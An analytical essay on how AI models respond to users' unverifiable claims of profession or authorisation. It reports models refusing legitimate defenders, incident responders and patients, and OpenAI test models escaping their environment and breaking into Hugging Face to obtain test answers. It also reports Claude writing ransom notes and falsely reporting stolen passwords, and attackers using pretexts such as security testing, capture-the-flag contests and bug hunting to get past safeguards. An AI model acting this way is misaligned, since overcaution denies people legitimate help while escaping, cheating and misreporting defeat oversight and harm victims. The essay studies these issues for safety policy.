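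Real requests are rarely this symmetrical, and Mattsson and colleagues also give a case where public advice works. The AI knows which of four situations the players are in, and this knowledge helps only the defender in two of them and only the attacker in the other two. Always revealing the situation leaves the defender's average at ½, while revealing it only when it helps the defender raises the average to ¾, without hurting the defender in the other two situations. A partial answer to the nurse can work similarly, because the warning signs of an overdose are more useful to someone treating a patient than to someone poisoning one.

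Safe-completion training leaves less for a claim to unlock, and it also seems to limit the harm when a model gives an unsafe answer. Yuan and colleagues tested this on requests related to biological risk. Graders rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of the unsafe answers from GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained this way, and in 42.7% of those from o3, which was trained to comply or refuse. The two models differ in other ways, so the training may not explain the whole gap.

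### What a weak claim can still do

A claim that is poor evidence about a user can still shift blame. If someone posed as a nurse and a poisoning followed, most of the blame would pass to that person, as with OpenAI's false shopkeeper. This reasoning has some merit, since a locksmith deceived by a forged letter has behaved decently even if a burglary follows.

However, the excuse is weaker for a policy than for a single decision, where a lie may come as a surprise. A developer who expects 50 of every 620 claimants to be lying, and helps all 620, has accepted 50 misuses in advance. The shift in blame might reasonably decide the matter only when the benefits and harms are nearly equal.

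A false claim can also breach the developer's terms, which gives the developer grounds to close the account or, with a business customer, to enforce a contract. Lying then carries some risk, so the claim is not pure cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats pure cheap talk and fully verifiable information as the two ends of a continuum, with most real communication in between. *Verification Required* (2026) models one intermediate case, in which the listener can pay to check some of the speaker's claims and punishes blatant lies that it detects.

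How well a penalty deters lying depends on how often lies are caught. If the developer catches one lie in 100, the penalty has to be more than 100 times as large as the gain from a lie. Losing a free account that takes two minutes to replace is far too small a penalty. A hospital that could lose its contract has much more reason to be careful about what its staff tell the model.

Some people will hesitate to lie even if nobody is checking. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty* tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, who played an online game in which they could gain by evading tax. Ten of the oaths raised compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. An oath resembles an attestation, a formal statement accepted as true without independent proof. Spence includes psychological costs among the costs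 of signalling, so an oath that feels worse to break than to keep can work as a weak signal. Asking users to explicitly confirm a professional purpose might thus deter a few liars with almost no burden on honest users. But some oaths worked much better than others, and neither the experts nor the laypeople in the study could predict which would work best. A tax game is also weak evidence of how people intent on serious harm would behave.

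A more ordinary use of a claim is to show what help the user wants. A nurse on a children's ward needs different information from one in a care home, and a security engineer wants less explanation of basic terms than a student does. Here users are like Sally when only one of the jobs suits her, because a false description gets them an answer that fits them badly. The model can accept such a claim when choosing the level and focus of an answer it would have given anyway. But on a dual-use request, a better fit can make the answer dangerous, since one written for a clinician may contain amounts that the model would have left out for the public. Users could also get a suitable answer by describing the task without mentioning a job, which would give the model less reason to relax its restrictions.

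Finally, a claim can come with details that are hard to fake, and follow-up questions can draw these out. But Mattsson and colleagues point out that an attacker may invent experiences, or behave well for several rounds to get valuable advice later. Whether the questions help depends on what the AI can verify and how much effort a convincing imitation takes.

AI is reducing that effort. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved applicants' cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't win them more interviews, because the gains came mostly in standardised passages that influence recruiters less. The study concludes that the letters became less informative overall. The economist Bo Cowgill argues in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that AI can either blur or sharpen the difference between strong and weak candidates, depending on the conditions. For claims to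 a chatbot, blurring seems more likely. A liar can ask one model to write a plausible professional background and paste it into another, while a tired nurse may type one line with a spelling mistake. Rewarding detail would favour the liar and encourage honest users to disclose confidential information about patients or clients.

### How much does the answer add?

All the calculations above depend on the harm that an answer adds. If the information is easy to find elsewhere, this may be much less than the harm the user goes on to do. Yuan and colleagues describe a similar OpenAI policy, based on whether a response would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's risk threshold that also counts only material uplift, meaning help beyond other publicly available research or tools. It criticises the threshold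 for not defining how much uplift is material.

Availability elsewhere also reduces the benefit to honest users, though often by less than it reduces the harm. In the earlier example with a harm-to-benefit ratio of 50, if 95% of malicious users would have succeeded without the model, the added harm per misuse falls to 2.5. Honest users could also have looked up the answer, but the model saves them time and mistakes. If half the benefit remains, the ratio is 2.5 ÷ 0.5 = 5, which is low enough to help everyone in the example without requiring a claim.

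Measuring how much a model adds is hard because the result depends on the task. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices working on computer-based biology problems were 4.16 times as accurate with AI models as with the internet alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble part of the work of building a virus. Of those with an AI model, 5.2% completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, and the difference was not significant. Participants with a model seemed somewhat more likely to get through the intermediate steps. The trial ended in August 2025, and models have improved so much since then that it is weak evidence about current ones.

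*LLMs Didn't Help Novices Build Viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that novices are the wrong people to study, because help to experts matters more and comes sooner. If that is right, any exception based on profession is a problem, because the malicious users who could do the most with a detailed answer would often be trained biologists and could truthfully say so.

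## How do models respond to such claims in tests?

In most tests, claiming a job or permission changes how AI models answer, often to the user's disadvantage. Some researchers send a model the same request with and without the claim. Others compare real users' requests, some of which included an explanation.

### Defenders who said they were authorised

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024. Every request came from a legitimate defender, so every refusal was a false refusal. Claude refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%, and the overall rate was 12.2%.

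| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a sign of authorisation, such as "blue team" (the defending side) | 21.8% |
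| Without a sign of authorisation | 11.6% |
| With both attack vocabulary and a sign of authorisation | 50.0% |

The published percentages imply that the 50% figure is based on only about ten requests with both features, five of which the models refused. Around 130 requests had any sign of authorisation.

One possible explanation is that certain words trigger refusals. Campbell and colleagues trained simple programs to predict which requests the models would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A program given only whether a request contained attack vocabulary or a sign of authorisation scored 0.572. One given a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. They conclude that models react to how closely a request resembles harmful ones, rather than to single words. This is a reasonable reading, but the first program would have missed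 most refusals even if the words had a strong effect wherever they appeared, because about four in five refused requests had neither feature.

Another explanation is that models may have learned to treat a mention of permission as a warning sign, because attackers often pretend to have it. The researchers had an AI model rewrite requests to remove the signs of authorisation, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Taken at face value, the drop means the claim accounts for about eight of the ten percentage points between the two groups. But the paper describes the rewritten requests as ones that the models had refused. If the researchers retried only those, the rate could only fall, and some of the drop would be due to chance, because models' replies vary. The one rewrite shown in the paper also changes the student's stated purpose.

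The requests in the two groups may also have differed. People tend to explain themselves when they know a request looks bad, so students may have mentioned the competition mostly when asking for something risky. The labelling was crude too, since "our network" counted as a sign of authorisation. The researchers detected refusals by searching for set phrases. Some of these were warnings about misuse, which can also appear in a helpful answer. In a check of 200 replies, this method counted 50% as refusals, while human readers counted 35%. The study is good evidence that an explanation didn't reliably help these students, but weaker evidence that it hurt them.

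### The same request with and without a claim

In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) sent models the same requests with and without a claim about the user's job, so that differences between requests wouldn't affect the comparison. They tested four small models of the kind a law office can run on its own computers to keep case files confidential. The 1,000 requests sounded harmful but weren't, and covered subjects such as violence and sex. The researchers sent each request alone, with a claim to be a defence lawyer, and with a claim to be legal counsel at a national supreme court. They also tried an opening that told the model its usual restrictions didn't apply. The refusal rates in English were as follows.

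| Model | No claim | Defence lawyer | Supreme court counsel | Told to drop restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 11.1% | 13.2% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.7% | 15.2% | 21.8% | 9.3% |
| Apertus 8B | 5.6% | 14.3% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.2% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 3.1% |

Both claims clearly increased refusals in every model except Qwen. In the last column, Gemma refused an open attempt to switch off its restrictions less often than it refused the lawyer. This is hard to explain with the suspicion theory, because if Gemma had refused the lawyer for fear of a trick, it should have refused the open attempt at least as often. Llama's results fit the theory much better.

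The effect also appeared in ordinary legal work, at least for some models. Kucherenko and colleagues asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss Federal Supreme Court judgments. The supreme court claim raised Llama's refusals of the English text from 18.8% to 69.0%, while Gemma and Qwen refused almost nothing with or without it. The effect also varied by language. On the original 1,000 requests, the claim raised Apertus's refusals from 1.4% to 25.1% in French, but only from 1.9% to 3.5% in German.

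The experiment lacks a control in which the user claims something irrelevant, such as being a baker. Rewording the legal claims didn't remove the effect, but any sentence about the user might have had some effect. The requests also weren't written for lawyers, so they may have seemed odd coming from a supreme court counsel.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on protein-design requests and found refusal rates ranging from under 1% to about 95%. For five of the models and 36 of the requests, it also tested a claim made by someone other than the user: a statement in the model's standing instructions that the user was a credentialed researcher doing approved work.

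Adding the statement didn't reduce refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals of benign requests rose from 41.7% to 61.7%, and Claude Opus 4.7's from 91.7% to 100%. Both refused every riskier request with or without the statement. Mistral Large 3 and Amazon Nova Pro refused almost nothing either way. The benign figures come from 12 requests repeated five times each, so a few requests switching to refusal could account for Sonnet's rise. Anthropic's system returned most of its models' refusals as filtered content, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign that a filter outside the model was responding to the biology.

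### Doctors get more, and are believed more

In medicine, claiming to be a professional often helps. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) gave models the same clinical problems, worded as a physician or a layperson would put them. When good clinical advice conflicted with a model's safety training, answers to laypeople included the right action 13.1 percentage points less often than answers to physicians. In one case, which *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) also discusses, a psychiatrist got detailed guidance on safely reducing a dose, while a patient with the same problem got a general referral.

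This restriction is hard to defend as a way of preventing harm. The patient already has the medicine and is the person at risk from stopping it badly. Anyone can claim to be a psychiatrist, so the restriction mainly affects patients who are honest about who they are.

IatroBench's *The Identity Gap* reports that all five models in its main comparison of 22 matched pairs of cases gave physicians better guidance. Claude Opus had the largest gap. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern because its content filter blocked 33% of the answers to physicians. Professional wording can thus lead a model to give a fuller answer and then cause a filter to block it. The size of the measured gap also depends on the grading method. The benchmark's main automated judge found no harm from omissions in 86.6% of the answers where a more structured assessment found some.

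A claimed profession can also make a model accept a falsehood. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.2 million trials with five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and 500 medical questions. A user presented as a physician, nurse, medical student or layperson stated something false. When the user was challenging an answer the model had already got right, the model accepted the falsehood 9.0% of the time from physicians, 8.2% from medical students, 5.8% from nurses and 5.1% from laypeople.

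Oddly, the models complied more often with supposed medical students than with supposed nurses, which suggests that they weren't weighing expertise sensibly. The models also differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B complied less than 1% of the time, whatever the claimed role, while a DeepSeek model complied 20.8% of the time for claimed physicians and 9.8% for claimed laypeople. GPT-OSS-120B also graded all the answers, including its own, although its judgements agreed well with human ones in a sample of 480.

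Ping and colleagues also had users cite invented sources. Citing several fake sources in an opening message raised the rate at which models gave in from 2.0% to 3.1%. When users cited them to challenge an earlier answer, the rate fell from 8.7% to 5.7%, and the models' written reasoning showed closer scrutiny of the evidence. A user who lies may therefore do worse by adding detail than by simply insisting.

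The medical evidence is thinner for newer commercial models. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a test of 20 models on 610 mental-health conversations, only two models refused anything. Claude Opus 5 refused ten conversations, mostly questions about psychiatric medicines and requests in a clinician's voice about patient care, and Claude Fable 5 refused three. The test didn't include a layperson's version of each request, so we can't tell whether the clinician's voice affected the refusals. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports much higher refusal rates for Fable 5, between 8.0% and 99.4% on five of eight sets of medical questions. That study didn't vary who was asking, and its results probably reflect the strict biology classifiers that Anthropic used at launch.

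### What an assistant remembers

A user can also influence a model without offering any justification if the assistant remembers earlier conversations. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmless memories affect answers to harmful requests. They combined five models with five memory systems, filled the memories with everyday conversations from ten invented users, and sent requests from established safety tests. They also sent the same requests to each model without any memory.

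Every combination gave harmful answers more often with memory than without. The smallest rise was for GPT-4o-mini, from 23.1% to 26.8%, and the largest was for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 9.0% to 30.9%. In one example, an assistant with a user's hiking trips in its memory treated a harmful request as a question about campfires and gave detailed instructions. Guo and colleagues use the term "intent legitimation" for cases where the model uses true but irrelevant facts to infer an innocent purpose that the user never stated.

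Adding memories of conversations about a single theme, such as money troubles or depression, increased harmful answers mainly for requests related to that theme. In Qwen3-8B, memories also moved the model's internal representation of harmful requests towards that of harmless ones. In a harder set of requests, phrased to suit each invented user, the largest increase in harmful answers was for a bereaved woman who relied on the assistant for emotional support. Users whose assistants hold the most information about them may therefore be the most exposed to harmful answers.

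A simple remedy worked fairly well. Before answering, the assistant looked for memories that might make the request seem legitimate, and added a reminder not to use them as an excuse. For GPT-4o-mini, this cut harmful answers by 19% to 32%, depending on the memory system. With two of the three systems, harmful answers became less common than in the version without memory. The third system lost much of its ability to answer questions about the user's past.

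Different starting refusal rates may partly explain why a remembered hobby made models refuse less while a stated job made them refuse more. The legal requests were harmless and the models already answered most of them, so refusals had far more room to rise than to fall. Guo and colleagues used harmful requests that models mostly refused, which left more room for refusals to fall. Any extra text that made the models less consistent could have produced both results. But that wouldn't explain why memories had the most effect when their theme matched the request, so their content must matter too.

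How a fact reaches the model may also matter. "I am authorised" reads like a defence against an objection, while a stored note about hiking is just background. Testing this would require giving the same model the same fact in both forms, with harmful and harmless requests, which none of these studies did. The nurse who asks about drug combinations could be treated differently by an assistant that remembers her job than by one she tells on the spot.

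### When users state a motive

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave nine models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, requests with no stated motive, a benign one or a malicious one. For 45 innocuous requests, such as one for classic jokes, models often complied when the motive was benign and refused in various ways when it was malicious. For 440 requests that looked harmful on the surface, refusals were more common whatever the motive, but the style of refusal still changed with it. The models clearly used the stated motive, much as OpenAI's rules on admitted harmful intent require.

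The same researchers asked 480 people in the United States to play users with assigned motives and rate the replies, for 3,840 ratings in all. The motive made almost no difference to the ratings. The strongest influence was whether the reply matched what the participant expected, and participants preferred full answers even when playing someone with bad intentions. Their favourite alternative to a full answer was partial compliance, which gives general information without usable detail. It reduced positive ratings by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The nine models seldom used it, and the scoring models that developers use in training often ranked it last.

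This supports the partial answers that safe-completion training encourages, but Zheng and colleagues defined partial compliance as a deliberately vague answer with no explicit refusal, so the user may not realise that anything is missing. That could be dangerous for a nurse who needs a complete list. The participants were also only pretending to need the answers, such as a joke for a coffee-table book, so they lost nothing if an answer was vague.

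### Nationality, education and dialect

Users also reveal things about themselves that shouldn't affect whether they get help. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan et al., 2024) found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 answered factual questions less accurately for users described as less educated, and even less accurately if those users were also from outside the United States. The researchers also read through refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's responses to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users.

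Results for newer models are mixed. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B by asking them to complete 2,219 sentences about race, gender, religion and politics. Some users said they were Black, White or Singaporean, while others stated no identity but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English. Qwen never refused. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse users who said they were Black than users who said they were White, and 1.8 points less likely to refuse users who said they were Singaporean. It rarely refused users who wrote in a dialect.

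Haq and Saldías attribute this to safety filters that react to stated identities and miss dialect, but their own breakdown of the failures suggests another cause. Only 38 of the 1,743 failures to complete a sentence were outright refusals, and users who said they were White received the most, 15. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. Gemma evaded 95 times when the prompt was in Standard English with no stated identity and 116 times when it was in African American English, so dialect doesn't seem to have unlocked anything. Gemma seems to have misinterpreted prompts in which users introduced themselves. It evaded most often, 630 times, when the user said he was Black, which is unequal service whatever the cause.

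Other tests find differences in the answers themselves. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 changed their answers in response to cues about a user's ethnicity and gender in every application it tested, including medical advice and eligibility for government benefits. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts about demographic groups when they were written in English and none when they were written in Swahili, while Gemini refused none in either language. That test varied the prompt's language rather than the user's identity, but someone asking GPT-5.2 in Swahili would still have got answers that someone asking in English didn't.

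None of these identity tests covers the leading models of late 2026. Results differ widely even between models of the same generation, so the older findings may not apply to them.

### Claims with nobody behind them

In nearly all these experiments, researchers wrote the claim, and no real lawyer, doctor or patient made it. Kucherenko and colleagues did adapt their supreme court wording from prompts in use at such a court. A paired test can show that a claim changed the answer, but not whether the change was right, because the claim is neither true nor false. By the previous section's reasoning, whether the change was right would depend on how often honest and dishonest users make the claim, and an experimenter who attaches it to every request has fixed that frequency in advance.

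The cyber-defence requests did come from real people, but all of them were honest. A model that believed every claim of authorisation would have scored perfectly on that test, but it would also have helped any attacker who made the same claim. In Guo and colleagues' test, every request was harmful, so a model that refused everything would have scored best. Neither test can be used to identify a good policy for a service with both honest and malicious users.

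Most of the tests also stop after one reply. A real nurse who got a refusal might explain further, rephrase the question, try another model or give up, and so might someone planning harm. How much a refusal harms an honest user or slows a dishonest one depends on what they do next, which these tests didn't measure.

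## What has happened when false claims were believed and true ones refused?

When people make these claims outside the laboratory, investigators can sometimes find out whether they were true. Most documented cases concern computer security, where attackers and defenders do much of the same work and AI developers employ teams to look for hackers among their users.

### Attackers who posed as security testers

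Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to break into networks, steal data and threaten to publish it. The criminal claimed to be testing network security under official support contracts. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and some ransom demands exceeded $500,000.

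Claude looked for vulnerable systems, assisted during live break-ins and sorted the stolen files. It used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Even a genuine testing contract doesn't cover a ransom note, so Claude kept helping after the work no longer fit the user's claim. A model that believed the claim could still have refused to help with the extortion on those grounds.

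Anthropic banned the accounts and began developing a classifier for this kind of activity, along with another detection method. It doesn't say how it discovered the campaign or how much the cover story contributed.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Its operators said they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. Anthropic says this pretence was the key to getting Claude to take part. Claude then did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

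Each task looked legitimate on its own, but the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. At its peak, the operation made several requests a second. A real security firm might automate its tests too, so speed alone proves little. But a real firm would have had clients who could confirm the work, and Anthropic doesn't mention anyone asking for the clients' names.

Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified victims and the authorities. It then improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Claude's own claims were also unreliable. It sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

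Outsiders could do little to check Anthropic's account, since only Anthropic had seen the conversations. *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), from the security company Check Point Research, notes that independent researchers disputed the account because it included none of the technical traces that would let others look for the same attacker.

### A competition entrant and a student

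Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an attacker with links to China who asked Gemini, Google's AI model, to find weak points in a system the attacker had already broken into. Gemini replied that a detailed answer wouldn't be safe. The attacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag competition, in which people practise hacking, and Gemini provided useful information. The attacker later used the same excuse for other tasks, including phishing.

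This is the clearest sign in these cases that a claim changed the model's response, because Gemini had already refused the same user. The comparison is not quite controlled, since the attacker also reworded the request when adding the claim.

An Iranian state-sponsored group that Google calls TEMP.Zagros posed as a student working on a final university project or writing a paper. While asking Gemini for help with a script, the group revealed the address of a server it used to control its attacks and an encryption key. Google used this information to disrupt the wider campaign. In both cases, Google disabled the attackers' accounts or other assets and strengthened its classifiers and Gemini.

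A model can wrongly believe or wrongly refuse almost the same claim. Google points out that the competition questions would have been harmless from a real entrant. The students in the cyber-defence competition described in the previous section were real entrants, and models refused about a fifth of their requests that mentioned authorisation.

### The Mexican government breach

In February 2026, the Israeli startup Gambit Security reported that an unknown person had used Claude to attack Mexican government agencies and steal tax and voter records, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). SC Media reports that the attacker presented the work as bug hunting, which means looking for security flaws so they can be fixed. Claude warned the user about signs of malicious intent but eventually complied, according to a news report quoted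 in Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. Claude also flagged requests to delete logs and command histories. These requests were evidence against the bug-hunting claim, because an honest bug hunter has little reason to hide their tracks, but the attacker got past that objection too.

Mexican authorities denied the breach, but OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, classes it as an actual harm. The evidence for the breach is good because investigators recovered records from the attacker's own servers. Check Point Research describes 1,088 prompts that led to 5,317 commands across 34 sessions, and counts nine compromised agencies between late December and mid-February. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts involved. According to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI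 Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*, the company said Claude Opus 4.6, its latest model at the time, included tools to disrupt such activity.

The size of the theft is less certain than the misuse of Claude. SC Media puts the theft at nearly 195 million taxpayer records, well above Mexico's population, so the total presumably includes companies, duplicates or people who have died.

It is also unclear how much, if at all, the bug-hunting story helped the attacker, but it evidently wasn't enough by itself. Check Point Research says that Claude correctly identified the early requests as offensive and refused them, and that the attacker then got past the safeguards by other means.

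### Claims that come with the product, and attacks that need none

Check Point Research found that EvilTokens, a phishing service sold to other criminals, has a false claim of authorised security testing built in. Every customer's requests include the claim, though customers neither type it nor see it. The research on honesty found that many people are reluctant to lie, but that reluctance offers no protection here because customers don't have to tell the lie themselves.

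In another of Check Point Research's cases, investigators found no sign that anyone had tried to get around the safeguards. The operator of Bissa Scanner, a tool that broke into more than 900 systems, used Claude to read the tool's code, fix problems and decide which victims were worth pursuing. Much of this resembles ordinary programming, which users can request without giving a reason, so a model that ignored every unverifiable claim would have been no better protected against this misuse.

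In the best-known allegation outside computer security, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT accepted his claim that his requests were for fiction and gave him harmful information. They sued in August 2025 (*Raine v. OpenAI*), and OpenAI denies responsibility. That December, OpenAI issued new principles for teenage users that require its models to keep to their limits even when a teenager presents a request as fiction.

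### Hugging Face's responders

The most prominent case of legitimate users being turned away followed a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between July 9 and July 13, 2026, an autonomous AI system got into part of its infrastructure and left a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's responders first tried to reconstruct the intruder's actions using leading commercial AI models. This meant submitting large volumes of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

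The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Z.ai, which they could run on their own computers. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the commercial models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which Hugging Face said "refused a large part of that work". Anthropic had just added a stricter classifier to Fable 5, which may explain some of the blocks.

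Hugging Face says the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It doesn't say whether its staff told the models who they were or why they needed help. If a classifier was reacting to the attack commands, an explanation might have made no difference. The case is therefore strong evidence that safeguards can block legitimate work in an emergency, but weaker evidence that a model rejected a true claim.

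On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder had been a combination of its own models. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities, with their refusals reduced and without the classifiers it uses in its public products. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. The responders faced stricter safeguards than the intruder, though nobody had lied to obtain the looser ones. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, a form of verified access, so that Hugging Face's staff could use OpenAI's models for defence. In its account, OpenAI doesn't discuss the refusals the responders met, which involved a competitor's models.

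Hugging Face recommends that defenders have a capable model ready to run on their own infrastructure before an incident. Using its own infrastructure also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face adds that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It says the lockout did little lasting damage, but few organisations have as much AI expertise or computing power. A hospital might have to choose during a break-in between a slower manual investigation and handing its logs to a model it has never tested.

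### Complaints from other professionals

In The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, a newsletter writer says that his own team recently had a problem like Hugging Face's. In *The safety penalty*, security researchers at Cisco Talos use the title phrase for the friction that arises when safeguards meant for the general public get in the way of legitimate security work.

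techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) gives a more detailed account. In November 2026, this product engineer asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product of the engineer's own. It found a simple oversight that needed a one-line fix, but a safeguard then stopped the work. The engineer had run into the same problem before, when trying to find out whether attackers could adapt a published exploit for use against the company's services. Claude directed the engineer to an older model, which also resisted. The engineer could have applied for an exemption, but objected to waiting several business days and sending in an identity document with no guarantee of approval.

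The engineer says the product was "provably" under their control. That might be easy to prove to a person who could ask for company records, but it's harder in a coding session. Having a product's source code is better evidence of authorisation than claiming to own it, but anyone can download open-source code, and a thief may have stolen private code. A model can still assess whom a request would help without deciding who the user is. Fixing a flaw in the code is much more useful to an owner than to a thief, while working out whether a published exploit can be adapted against a live service would help both.

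These refusals are pushing cybersecurity vendors towards products that combine several models, and towards open-weight models they host themselves, according to TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026). A vendor that does this gets its work done, but the developer of the original model can no longer watch for misuse. Attackers can also host their own models, and Check Point Research found users on underground forums recommending this as a way to avoid monitoring.

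Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that commercial developers should make advanced security capabilities widely available and rely on monitoring and rapid response to catch abuse, because defenders greatly outnumber attackers and would gain more from the access. The espionage case partly supports this argument, since monitoring did catch the operators. But they had already broken into several organisations by then, and banning them could not recover stolen data.

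### Why the cases can't be turned into a rate

Reported cases are a poor basis for comparing how many liars got help with how many professionals were refused it, because they include only the liars somebody detected and the professionals who complained. Check Point Research says all the operations it documented came to light through the attackers' own mistakes or through monitoring by AI providers, never through the victims' defences. A liar who made no obvious mistakes and kept to modest requests might never appear in any report.

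This also makes it hard to test Saxe's claim that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on commercial models, where dedicated teams watch for them. Most of the cases above involve Claude or Gemini, but this is weak evidence against his claim because when AI providers do much of the detecting, the cases will mostly involve their own models, whatever most attackers use. If an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, no provider is there to catch them.

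The complaints are selective in a different way, because engineers who write blogs are much more likely to publicise a refusal than night-shift nurses, and a user who gets a vague answer may not realise that a fuller one was available. Complaints can also be hard to check. OpenAI's disclosure confirms that Hugging Face was the victim of a real attack, but readers of techtipsy's post, like Claude, have only the engineer's word about who owns the product.

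Suppose a developer bans 20 accounts in a year for falsely claiming to do security testing, while 10,000 honest users make the same claim. If the developer catches half of the liars, there were 40 of them, or 0.4% of everyone making the claim. If it catches one in 50, there were 1,000, or 9.1%. By the earlier calculation, a 0.4% share would justify helping people who make the claim as long as one misuse does less than 250 times as much harm as one legitimate use does good. At 9.1%, that limit falls to 10. The number of bans alone therefore can't settle whether to help them. These figures are invented because developers seldom publish the real ones.

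The cases also differ too much in scale to be compared by counting them. The Mexican attacker sent over a thousand prompts and compromised nine agencies, while techtipsy's blocked session may have set an engineer back an afternoon. But refusals can also do serious harm if they delay the repair of a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. This harm is particularly easy to miss because nobody writes an incident report about a break-in that a refused fix would have prevented.

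Believing false claims may also lead to refusing true ones. Anthropic and Google both strengthened their classifiers after uncovering false claims. Stricter detection of attack commands is likely to affect people who study them for a living, so the false claims made in 2025 may have led to some of the refusals in 2026. Nobody has shown, however, that the classifiers Anthropic improved after the 2025 attacks were the ones that blocked Hugging Face.

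Refusals of honest users are easier to measure than false claims that models believed. Cisco Talos advises organisations to monitor how often models refuse their requests. If all of a security team's work is authorised, nearly every refusal is a mistake, so dividing refusals by total requests would closely estimate the team's rate of mistaken refusals. That rate would apply only to the team's own work and models, but a developer could combine figures from many such customers.

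## When can verification replace taking the user's word?

Verified access programmes are meant to establish who users are before they make a request. Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme only after the break-in, too late to help its investigation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now all run such programmes for cybersecurity. According to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, Google's Fairwind Program offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual cyber safeguards.

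### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Its announcement, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, still barred approved users from stealing data, deploying malware and testing systems without permission. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* reports that OpenAI said on April 14 it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for finding new flaws, writing exploits and testing security.

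According to OpenAI, an individual needs a paid plan and a physical security key before the identity check can begin. The key is a small device that holds a login credential nobody can copy to another device. In the next step, described in Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, a company called Persona checks a government ID and OpenAI considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device. OpenAI then decides whether to grant access. It turns down anyone under 18 and doesn't offer the programme in every region.

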